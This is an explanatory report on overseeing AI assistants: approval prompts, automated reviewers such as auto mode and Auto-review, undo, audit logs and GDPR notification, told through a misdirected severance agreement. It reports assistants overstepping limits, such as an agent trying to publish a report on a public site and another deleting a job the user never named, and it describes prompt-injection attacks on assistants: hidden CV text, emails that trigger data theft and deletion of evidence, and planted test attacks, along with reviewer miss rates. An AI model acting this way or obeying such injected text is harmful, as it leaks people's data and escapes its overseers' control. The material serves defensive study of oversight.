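Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. This may partly be because rejecting a bad plan also prevents the bad actions that would have followed from it, so some of the actions users approve have in effect been checked already. People also expect to revise a plan, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that they pay less attention to single actions.

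This explanation works less well for the severance agreement, because the two Chens come to light only after the manager has approved the plan.

### When not reading is reasonable

People may also skip prompts because reading them isn't worth the time. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and that careful reading takes 20 seconds:

20 seconds × 1,000 = 20,000 seconds ≈ 5.6 hours

A user who reads every approval prompt spends about 5.6 hours reading for each harmful one they encounter. If careful reading catches half of the harmful prompts, the user spends about 11 hours for each one caught, or $667 at a dollar a minute. A programmer who keeps every version of every file can undo most mistakes in a few minutes, so skimming is sensible for that programmer, at least until a command appears that can't be undone.

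Whether checking is worthwhile for confidential files depends on whether the manager can tell which prompts involve them. In the running example, one in a hundred sends of confidential files is wrong. If she reads only the prompts for confidential files, she spends 33 minutes, or $33 of her time, for each wrong send she encounters, and a wrong send could cost $50,000.

Suppose that only one in 50 of her prompts concerns a confidential file and that all the prompts look alike. She has to read 5,000 of them to find one wrong send, which takes nearly 28 hours and costs about $1,670. That is still worthwhile for the company and the employee, who would bear most of the loss, but it may not be for the manager if the worst she faces is an unpleasant meeting. Showing her fewer prompts, or making the important ones look different, would bring the cost back towards $33.

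Some evidence suggests that people choose what to read. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. This helps with a strange request, but the manager expects an email to M. Chen.

Other answers are harder to explain as a reasoned decision to skip checking. When asked how they handle permission requests, 47.7% of respondents said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default; some chose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and only test whether the result ran.

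Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. If an assistant learned from a tired manager's approvals, it would stop asking her. Yan suggests turning repeated approvals into a rule for one recipient, which avoids this problem only if the manager makes the rule deliberately. Even people who had written rules approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests they were prompted to review.

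### Supervising an assistant that a website or email has misled

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how people supervise an AI assistant on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example by ticking a consent box in advance or wording a question to confuse. They gave 22 people 16 tasks, each with one such trick. Participants did eight tasks themselves. On the other eight, they supervised OpenAI's Operator, an early browsing assistant, by watching recordings of it at work, and could pause, let it continue or skip the task.

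Tang and colleagues write that in 14 of the 16 tasks, people avoided the tricks more often when supervising than when working alone, but their table lists 10 improvements, 4 ties and 2 declines. The largest improvement was for the ticked consent box, where avoidance rose from 33.3% to 80.0%. On a site that made registration look compulsory, avoidance fell from 40.0% to 25.0%.

Operator was responsible for much of the success in avoiding the tricks. When it ran alone in an earlier part of the study, it avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask its user about the other 5. With a person supervising, avoidance was above 90% on those 11. On the other 5, it ranged from 25.0% to 81.8% and averaged about 54%. People did worst on the decisions that the assistant had left to them, though these were also the hardest tricks for people working alone.

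Supervising narrowed what participants looked at. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, they answered "no" 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." This resembles automation bias. The manager would miss the second M. Chen in the same way, because she never opens that entry. When participants did avoid a trick, they often hadn't identified it. They had stopped the task because Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions.

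Each condition had about eleven people per task, so any single percentage could easily have come out differently. People watching a recording have less to do than a manager with her own work, so complacency may be worse in an office.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has compromised their AI assistant. Each of the 303 participants did three of nine realistic tasks with an assistant that the researchers had compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV changed the ranking of job candidates. In another, a malicious email made the assistant send out private information and delete the evidence. Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning: a single notice at the start, a reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted the work when the assistant's output was suspicious.

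| Noticed something unusual | Notice at the start | Reminder beside each answer | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 8.6% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| IT and coding experts | 6.8% | 18.4% | 22.2% |
| Other participants | 9.6% | 21.5% | 26.5% |

The count of people who "noticed" is generous because it includes those who answered "unsure" when asked afterwards. Only 2.7% of those with the notice and 17.2% of those with the alert could describe what had happened. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so small differences between the columns or rows mean little. The safer conclusion is that most people missed most of the attacks and that technical expertise gave no visible advantage.

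In the email task, the one closest to sending a confidential file, 9.3% of participants detected the attack with the notice and 15% with the interrupting alert. The alert made a much larger difference in a task about cover letters, where the rate rose from 6.3% to 40%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the effort of checking. Participants could read a bad cover letter in a minute, but in the email task they had to work out what the assistant had done in the mailbox. An alert on the severance agreement would likewise help little if the manager had to search her old correspondence to identify the address.

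Before the tasks, 75.9% of these participants said they often check an assistant's output, and most felt confident that they could spot a problem. The more confident participants were about as likely to notice an attack as the less confident (8.0% and 8.9%). The stakes also seem to have made little difference. Participants rated a medical report as the most serious task but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on it. The patient was fictional, however, so this is weak evidence about how people act when there are real consequences. The study is better evidence against relying on surveys such as Salerno's to find out how carefully people read.

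### What experience changes

With practice, people more often let an AI assistant work without approvals, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users of Claude Code by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The paper also measured interruptions per turn, which is one stretch of work between a user's message and the assistant's next stop. Experienced users interrupted in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had done about ten sessions.

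Experienced users intervene in one turn in 11, compared with one in 20 for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action beforehand to letting the assistant work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Part of the rise in interruptions may have causes other than closer watching. Someone who approves every action can object at the prompt and has less need to interrupt, so turning off the prompts would increase interruptions even if the person paid no more attention than before. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who found the assistant useful enough to keep using. Anthropic found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because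 the assistant was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Even if experienced users do watch more closely, stepping in when something looks wrong suits programming better than email. In a separate sample of about a million tool calls by assistants that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic judged only 0.8% irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as its example. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds. A manager who planned to step in would often find that the agreement had already been sent.

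### What training, warnings and accountability change

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice alone didn't overcome complacency, and training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A yearly course that tells staff to read approval prompts carefully is therefore unlikely to help much.

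Training with realistic failures looks more promising. In Li and colleagues' reminder and alert groups, over 90% of the minority who noticed an attack said they would be more careful in future, but the researchers didn't test whether they were. Visual-search research provides firmer evidence. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) gave searchers short bursts of practice in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. The searchers then missed fewer targets when these became rare again.

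A company could apply the same idea by planting test emails with a wrong recipient among the real approval prompts, and telling people immediately when they approve one. If one prompt in 50 were a test, a careful reader would see a bad one about every 17 minutes of reading instead of every 5.6 hours. The gate would have to block every test email from being sent. People might also learn to spot only the tests. Nobody appears to have tried this with an office assistant.

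Warnings help if they interrupt the person and the problem is quick to check. The single notice in Li and colleagues' study had little chance of working, because only 24% of those who received it could confirm afterwards that they had seen it. Warnings can also backfire. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the assistant more after seeing reminders or alerts, and some said the warnings had made them feel safer. A manager who clicks past an alert every day may start to see it as a sign that the system is protecting her.

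Accountability has better experimental support than general instructions to be careful. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students work with an imperfect automated aid in a simulated flight task. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, overlooked fewer problems and followed bad advice less often. This fits the reading-time example, in which the manager skims because most of the loss falls on someone else.

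How carefully people check depends partly on what they are held accountable for. A manager whose company measures how quickly she clears requests has a reason to approve them faster. Recording her name beside each approval won't help much if forty identical prompts arrive before lunch, because it makes her accountable for reading that she has no time to do.

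## Automated review in place of a person

If the manager gets forty identical prompts before lunch, her company could have a second AI model answer most of them. This automated reviewer checks each held action, then allows or blocks it. The best-documented examples are auto mode in Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, and Auto-review in OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. OpenAI has also adapted Auto-review for dots, which do ordinary office work.

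Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and to all Claude Code users in July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA*. A later version made auto mode the usual starting mode in a terminal or the VS Code editor on other plans too, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

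On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It would email Enterprise administrators before the change reached them. The help pages for Claude's browser extension list automatic approval as the default in the side panel for Cowork, though Anthropic still requires a person's approval for every action on some websites. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that the wider rollout is complete, so the manager should check the setting in whichever app she uses.

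### How the reviewer decides

Suppose Claude Code were handling the severance agreement and had written the tool call that emails it to M. Chen. According to Anthropic, the software would then work in this order:

1. It checks the standing rules. A "never" rule blocks the email and an "ask" rule sends it to the manager, without consulting the reviewer.
2. If no rule applies, it lets the action run if it only reads files or edits them inside the project folder.
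3. It passes most other actions, including this email, to the reviewer, which by default is another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.
4. If the reviewer blocks the email, Claude receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the job.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of Claude's tool calls. The software removes Claude's comments so that Claude can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It also removes the results of tool calls, because they may contain a stranger's hidden instructions. The reviewer got worse at catching overreach when Anthropic tried leaving this material in. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

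Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat anything the assistant chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the assistant picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job might belong to someone else. The two Chens present the same problem, so the reviewer might well block the email to the wrong Chen. But it might also block the email to the lawyer, because it never receives the address book entries that distinguish the two.

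OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area with set folders and limited network access. Auto-review reviews Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox, or to use an app in a way that would otherwise need a person's approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the assistant's visible messages and relevant tool results. It can also look things up, though it rarely does.

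Auto mode and Auto-review would both normally let the assistant open the pay sheet without review if it was in a folder the assistant was allowed to read. Auto mode's reviewer doesn't receive a record of file reads, so it could read a suspicious sentence in the covering note without knowing that the assistant had opened the pay sheet. Auto-review might receive that record, but it also reads the assistant's explanation of its actions, which may be wrong.

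### After a block

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant does next | Looks for another approach | Looks for a substantially safer approach, or stops and asks the user |
| When the software steps in | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user | After 3 blocks in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, it ends the current turn |
| How the user can overrule a block | By retrying the action with manual approval | By approving one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer can still refuse |

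Most of the automated reviewer's blocks never reach a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of those and blocked 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the blocks and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

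This suits programming, where there is often a safer way to get the same result. It is less suitable for a confidential file, because after a blocked email the assistant might try a link, and two more attempts could follow before auto mode goes back to asking for approval. The manager should be brought in after the first blocked send.

She can also give auto mode's reviewer a temporary instruction, such as "don't send anything until I've read it". The reviewer will enforce it until she lifts it, even if Claude decides the condition has been met. But the reviewer rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, so it can be lost when the software summarises a long session, as probably happened to Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. An "ask" rule can't be lost this way because it is stored in the settings.

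### Rules for data leaving the company

Auto mode has hard blocks, which apply whatever the user has written, and soft blocks, which the user can lift by specifically describing the action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that "clean up the repo" does not authorise Claude to overwrite a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

Sending secrets or code outside falls under a hard block, so auto mode should never approve it. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But the block depends on the reviewer recognising that an action would send a secret outside, and it can fail to. A company that needs more certainty can use a "never" rule, which ordinary software applies before the reviewer sees anything.

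The reviewer also checks where data is going. Before Claude uploads code to a repository, a shared store for a project's files, the reviewer checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine in one place can be a leak in another. At first it treats only the project folder and the repositories already connected to that folder as trusted, and the company has to specify any other trusted destinations.

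When the automated reviewer checks for public repositories, it assumes that a repository is private unless its name, its host or something earlier in the conversation indicates otherwise. It can't read the result of a command that looks up whether the repository is public. This leniency matters less for the severance agreement than it would for a business plan, because Anthropic's rules don't treat a private repository as a suitable place for personal data either.

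Some of the newer rules are close to what the severance job needs. One blocks sensitive details in anything Claude sends to others unless the user's own message authorised sending them to that recipient. Another lets a company list where it keeps sensitive data and who may receive it. If the list for the personnel folder named the law firm but not Northgate Office Supplies, the reviewer would have a reason to block the email to the wrong Chen without working out who he was. The list resembles the recipient labels used in information-flow control, but a model interprets it, so the same email could get a different verdict if the wording changed.

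Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which checking the destination helped. After Claude tried and failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

Nobody had told Claude to make the report public. It apparently treated the public site as a substitute for the drive. The case was fairly easy for the reviewer because a public site is recognisable from the command, whereas the supplier's address looks like any other business address. Anthropic also chose this example to illustrate the product, so it doesn't indicate how often the reviewer catches such attempts.

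### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers compared the reviewer with people on planted commands. Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database would score 7, and leaking a company's entire source code would score 10.

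Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions of each kind, and Anthropic flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. This would be true whenever Anthropic flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, but it doesn't report how often it flagged either kind.

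Auto mode sessions might attract more flags simply because they are longer. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Longer sessions may also get more done, so counting harm per session could be biased against auto mode.

People also choose when to approve actions themselves. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each tool call by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for severe harm, even if the people in them review well. The comparison did not adjust for this, and auto mode was still optional when the sessions took place.

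"Manual approval" doesn't always mean that a person approved the action. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had created standing rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. Some of the harm in the manual group may therefore have come from commands that nobody was asked about. The result is reasonable evidence that permission prompts, as programmers actually use them, let a good deal of harm through, but poor evidence of how well they work for a manager who reads every prompt for a confidential file.

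### Tests with planted attacks and altered records

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The attacks covered general failures, data theft and threats to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic improved the reviewer mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public and whether a project had unsaved changes.

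Apollo then tested the reviewer again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, old and new, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

That total includes attacks Anthropic had studied, which could exaggerate the improvement, but most of the improvement seems to have carried over to new attacks. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, halving it and adding the new misses gives about 8%. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Since the improvement came mostly from extra context, the test also suggests that a company would benefit from telling the reviewer who its lawyers are.

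Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios containing hidden instructions meant to cause something irreversible, such as a data leak or fraud, and ran each one ten times on every model, for 720 attempts per model.

| Model | With automated review | With no review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% of attacks succeeded | 0.09% on average |
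| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence of how well auto mode works, because only about two attacks in 2,160 succeeded against the three Claude models even without a reviewer. Auto-review had many more successful attacks to prevent, and it cut them by about 69%. The test is therefore stronger evidence that automated review can help than that Anthropic's reviewer is better than OpenAI's. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available in mid-July, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

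OpenAI's test of the dots reviewer is the closest to office work. OpenAI took records of its employees' dots and had GPT-6 Astra alter them so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the user's permission from a message. It made 30 cases for each of six kinds of problem, including disclosing data, communicating without authorisation and spending money.

The reviewer generally did well, but did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Each group had 30 cases, so a single case changes the score by more than three percentage points, and the slight difference could be due to chance. OpenAI also deliberately made many of the cases borderline and didn't expect a perfect score.

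Other tests, however, found the same weakness. Trębacz and colleagues reported that Auto-review blocked 99.3% of test cases involving three kinds of prompt injection, but 90.3% of cases in which the assistant went too far in trying to help. In March, Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real actions that went beyond what its staff had wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% (about nine). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had written as approval.

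With only 52 cases, the miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since. But misjudging what the user authorised is the mistake to worry about with the severance agreement. The instruction "Send it to our outside lawyer, M. Chen" looks like permission to send the email under review, even if it is addressed to the wrong Chen.

### What a reviewer does better than the manager

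An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and in the experiment with the testers its block rate stayed flat. It can also check every action that reaches it, even while the manager is asleep.

Wrongly refusing correct sends adds little cost. If the automated reviewer refuses 0.4% of them, as it did with ordinary actions at Anthropic, and each refusal costs $5, that adds an average of two cents per send. If it also catches 83% of wrong sends, the expected loss on the severance agreement falls from $500 to $85, compared with $415 under the manager's own approval.

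The reviewer could also choose which sends the manager checks. If 100 of 10,000 sends were wrong, then at the same rates it would block 83 of the wrong ones and about 40 correct ones. If the software passed every blocked send to her, two-thirds of her prompts would show a real mistake, compared with one in a hundred if she approved everything herself. This should help her considerably, because rare mistakes are easy to miss.

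Asking a person about an email the reviewer has blocked may not be enough. In Yan's study, people still approved 46% of the overreaching actions that an automated reviewer passed to them. The prompt should therefore include the reviewer's reason for blocking the email, not just ask again. In most Claude Code sessions, Claude now receives only a fixed phrase, "Blocked by classifier", which would be of little use to a person.

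### What it cannot decide for her

The 83% figure comes from programming, where an automated reviewer can often detect a dangerous action from the command. It can't detect that the lawyer changed firms on Friday if the manager heard this by phone and never typed it. If it caught only 20% of files sent to the wrong recipient, $400 of the $500 would remain, and the manager's approval would be worth about $68 even if she caught 17% of what was left.

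Her approval may still be worthwhile even if the reviewer does catch 83%. Checking the remaining sends would save her company another $14 on each severance agreement if she caught 17% of the mistakes. It would save $4 if she caught 5%, which is roughly the share of the reviewer's misses that the testers caught. Both amounts are more than the $1.50 the prompt costs. For the internal share that could do $3,000 of damage, she would save at most 87 cents, less than the prompt costs, so the reviewer can handle it alone.

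The reviewer may also share the assistant's blind spots. In auto mode, both are Anthropic models, so a flaw common to their training could cause the assistant to make a mistake and the reviewer to approve it. Hiding Claude's comments from the reviewer keeps them from influencing its decision but doesn't correct flaws the two models share. In the March tests, the reviewer missed 17% of Claude's real overreaching actions, but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. Shared blind spots could explain this difference, but the real cases may also have been subtler.

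OpenAI's test of the dots reviewer can't rule out the problem, because Astra, the model that powers dots, also created the test cases. Those cases are unlikely to include mistakes that Astra doesn't detect. A company could use a reviewer from a different developer, or test its reviewer on mistakes that its staff have found.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's request or other instructions clearly call for them. This makes Claude more likely to guess which Chen the manager meant instead of asking, and the reviewer would then have to catch any wrong guess.

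The strongest objection to automated review is that even an accurate reviewer's approval doesn't amount to the user's consent. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to sort out a problem with an insurer, and the assistant decides to send the employee's medical report. The reviewer may judge correctly that the insurer is genuine and the report is relevant, but the employee might rather lose the claim than share the report.

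A defender of automated review can reply that an approval given without reading isn't meaningful consent either. That is true, and it is a reason to ask about disclosures in a way that people will read. Anthropic's hard block fits this approach, because a user who wants to send a secret outside has to take a deliberate step. The block doesn't offer this protection when the reviewer fails to identify the information as secret.

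The person who approves a disclosure isn't always the right person to consent to it. In the severance job, the secret belongs largely to the departing employee, and the manager can't consent for the employee by pressing "Send". She can confirm, though, that the disclosure serves the purpose the company holds the agreement for.

Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a full replacement for human review. It advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and its documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work. Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article still approve messages to other people themselves. A platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses it for all his coding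 but approves each of Claude's comments on colleagues' work before it is sent. Anthropic selected these customers for a promotional article, so they aren't a representative sample, but both kept personal approval for sending messages, the step where the severance job also needs it.

The manager's company can set this up with an "ask" rule for the email tool, which auto mode can't override. The email would then go straight to the manager for approval, so the automated reviewer couldn't catch a wrong file or recipient. The reviewer would still handle the other steps that need checking, such as running the encryption program, which would leave her with fewer prompts and more attention for the email.

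## After a wrong disclosure: recall, notification and responsibility

Suppose the manager approves the email at 10:00 on Tuesday morning, and the severance agreement goes to M. Chen at Northgate Office Supplies. At 10:40, the company's lawyer calls to ask where it is.

The manager should first stop the assistant, because it may be about to send the password or a reminder to the same address. Her options after that depend on how the assistant sent the file.

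### What she can still call back

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully reversing an assistant's action. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change. The email fails the third condition once it reaches the supplier, even if someone later deletes it.

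*Revisable by Design* (2026) treats a sent email as an action that the sender can make up for with a correction. That works for an email with the wrong meeting time. But if a file about an employee's settlement goes to a supplier, a correction can't make him forget what he has read, and if he hasn't opened the attachment yet, it might prompt him to.

| What went out | What the manager can do | How long it works |
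|---|---|---|
| An email on a delay | Cancel it | Until the delay ends |
| A link | Close access | Until someone reads or downloads the file |
| A locked file without its password | Delete the password | As long as nobody obtains or guesses the password |
| A readable attachment | Ask the supplier to delete it | No fixed limit, but it depends on him |

Gmail lets users cancel a message for at most 30 seconds after sending it, so the lawyer's call comes far too late. Outlook can recall messages from mailboxes in the sender's own organisation, but not from those at a supplier. A company that wants more time to cancel has to hold outgoing emails itself.

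If the file was shared as a link, the storage service can usually show whether anyone has opened it. If nobody has, closing access prevents the disclosure. If the supplier has read the agreement in his browser, closing access only stops him from reading it there again. With the staged release described earlier, he has a locked file and the manager can delete the password.

If the attachment is readable, she should phone him, ask him not to open or forward it, and then confirm the request in an email that leaves out the employee's name. He needs to check his deleted items and downloads as well as his inbox. She should also ask whether an AI assistant reads his mail. An always-on assistant may have summarised the agreement before he saw the email, and deleting the email wouldn't delete the summary.

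### When undo protects better than a question

As before, a question before sending prevents an expected loss of p·d·L, where d is the chance that the manager catches the mistake at the prompt. Undo helps if she notices it afterwards, with probability n, and the file is still unread, with probability S, so it prevents p·n·S·L. Leaving aside what each costs, undo protects better if:

n·S > d

During a delayed send, S is 1 because nobody outside has the file. With a link, S falls over time. Suppose that each hour, half of the people who haven't opened a link open it. After one hour S is 0.5, so at d = 0.17 she would have to notice more than 34% of mistakes for undo to do better than the question. After four hours S is about 0.06, and undo would do worse even if she noticed every mistake.

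Undo is a better choice than approval prompts for many steps inside the company. If the assistant files a draft in the wrong folder, someone may notice the next day and still be able to fix it easily, and the manager doesn't have to approve every correct step. But in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy also erased changes that someone else had made since. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but the software left overlapping changes for a person to sort out.

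For the severance agreement, the company could hold the email for an hour after the manager approves it. In the earlier figures, the expected loss after her approval was $415 and a half-day delay cost $50, or about $12.50 an hour. The hold would pay for itself if it let her stop 3% of the remaining mistakes. The lawyer's call would have come in time to stop the email.

Companies shouldn't assume that an assistant comes with a way to recall a wrongly sent file. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on assistants with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any way to reverse what an assistant had done. That count includes systems that only correct the assistant's own memory, so even fewer could reverse effects in the outside world.

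An "Undo" button also works only if someone has correctly judged what the software can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools, and one of them then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Of the 148 ratings in that review, 75 matched the draft and 67 classed the action as harder to reverse than the draft had. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling users plainly when an action can't be undone and offering the best alternative. For the severance agreement, that could be a button that calls the recipient.

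### What the log has to show

The assistant's report that it "sent the agreement to M. Chen" is no help to the manager now. She needs a log that the gate kept, which the assistant could not edit. It should record:

- her request in her own words, and the rule that triggered the prompt
- the full address, the organisation, and where the assistant found the address
- the hashes of the approved draft and the locked copy, and the sources of both
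- the screen as she saw it, who approved it, and when it opened and closed
- the mail server's message number, the access settings, and any later visits to the link
- whether the password went out, when, and to which number.

The screen the manager saw matters because "approved by the manager, 10:00" could refer to approval of either of the two prompts compared earlier, and only one of them named the supplier's company.

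To make later changes to the log detectable, the software can add to each entry a hash that also covers the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Changing Tuesday's entry would then change every hash after it. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the company should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. The log also contains personal data, and adding a full copy of the agreement would create another file to protect. A hash of the agreement and a reference to the stored original are enough.

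*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests giving each action an identifier, so that people affected by it can challenge it without access to the whole record. The employee could then ask about the email by its identifier without seeing the manager's conversation with her assistant.

### Who has to be told, and by when

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even though nobody attacked the company. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* defines a personal data breach as including a security failure that leads to unauthorised disclosure. The manager's approval doesn't make the disclosure authorised, because she had no legitimate reason to give the supplier the agreement.

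Article 33 of the GDPR requires the company to notify the regulator of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires the company to tell the employee as well.

The 72 hours begin when the company becomes aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data (*Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, 2023). If the manager checks the log at 10:45 on Tuesday and finds the supplier's address, the company probably has until about 10:45 on Friday.

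An assistant makes it harder to determine when the company became aware of a wrong disclosure. Suppose a supplier who was sent a file by mistake replied at 10:10, "I don't think this is for me", and the assistant read the reply and filed it without alerting anyone. A regulator might ask why the company shouldn't be considered aware from 10:10. Replies like this should go straight to a person.

The EDPB's guidelines discuss a very similar case, in which a company accidentally sends personal data to a supplier it uses often. If the company knows the supplier well enough to trust it to follow instructions and delete the file, the risk may be low enough that the company doesn't have to notify the regulator. A password-protected file may also need no notification if the password never left the company. If the password later leaks, the company has to assess the risk again.

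In each case, Article 33 requires the company to document the facts, the effects and its response. The Greek regulator's guidance, HDPA's *Notification of data breaches*, lists the expected contents of a notification, which include the cause, the likely consequences and the measures taken. The company can send an incomplete notification and add to it later. If the assistant's provider processes the data for the company and discovers the breach first, Article 33 requires the provider to tell the company without undue delay.

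The 72-hour limit may change. The European Commission has proposed extending it to 96 hours and focusing on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It also favours 96 hours, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can't start until Parliament settles its position. The limit remains 72 hours until a new law applies.

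### What a lawyer would owe

Some professions add their own duties. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted with changes. Rule 1.6(c) requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent inadvertent disclosure of client information. The rule's official comment lists factors for judging those efforts, including how sensitive the information is, how likely disclosure is without further safeguards, and how much those safeguards would cost. These three factors are close to L, p and c in the earlier rule for deciding when to ask.

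Under Rule 4.4(b), a lawyer who receives a document relating to a client's case, and knows or should know that it was sent by mistake, must promptly tell the sender. The rule doesn't require the lawyer to delete the document and leaves that to other law. If the wrong M. Chen had been the employee's lawyer, the manager could have expected to be told of the mistake, but the rule places no duty on an office supplier.

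Acting quickly can also help preserve legal privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer out of evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), an accidental disclosure in a federal case doesn't waive privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. The rule wouldn't directly cover an email to a supplier outside any lawsuit, though many courts ask similar questions. A log showing that the manager saw the address, approved it and phoned the supplier within the hour would help show that she acted promptly. If the log also showed that she approved the email in two seconds, it might weaken the argument that she took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure.

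The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the existing duties of confidentiality and supervision to lawyers who use generative AI. A law firm therefore couldn't excuse a misdirected file by saying that an AI assistant had chosen the address.

### User, employer or developer

The assistant can't be held responsible in law, according to the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of the UK regulator's work on AI assistants. Such systems are not legal entities, and organisations remain responsible for the personal data they process, even if they blame the software.

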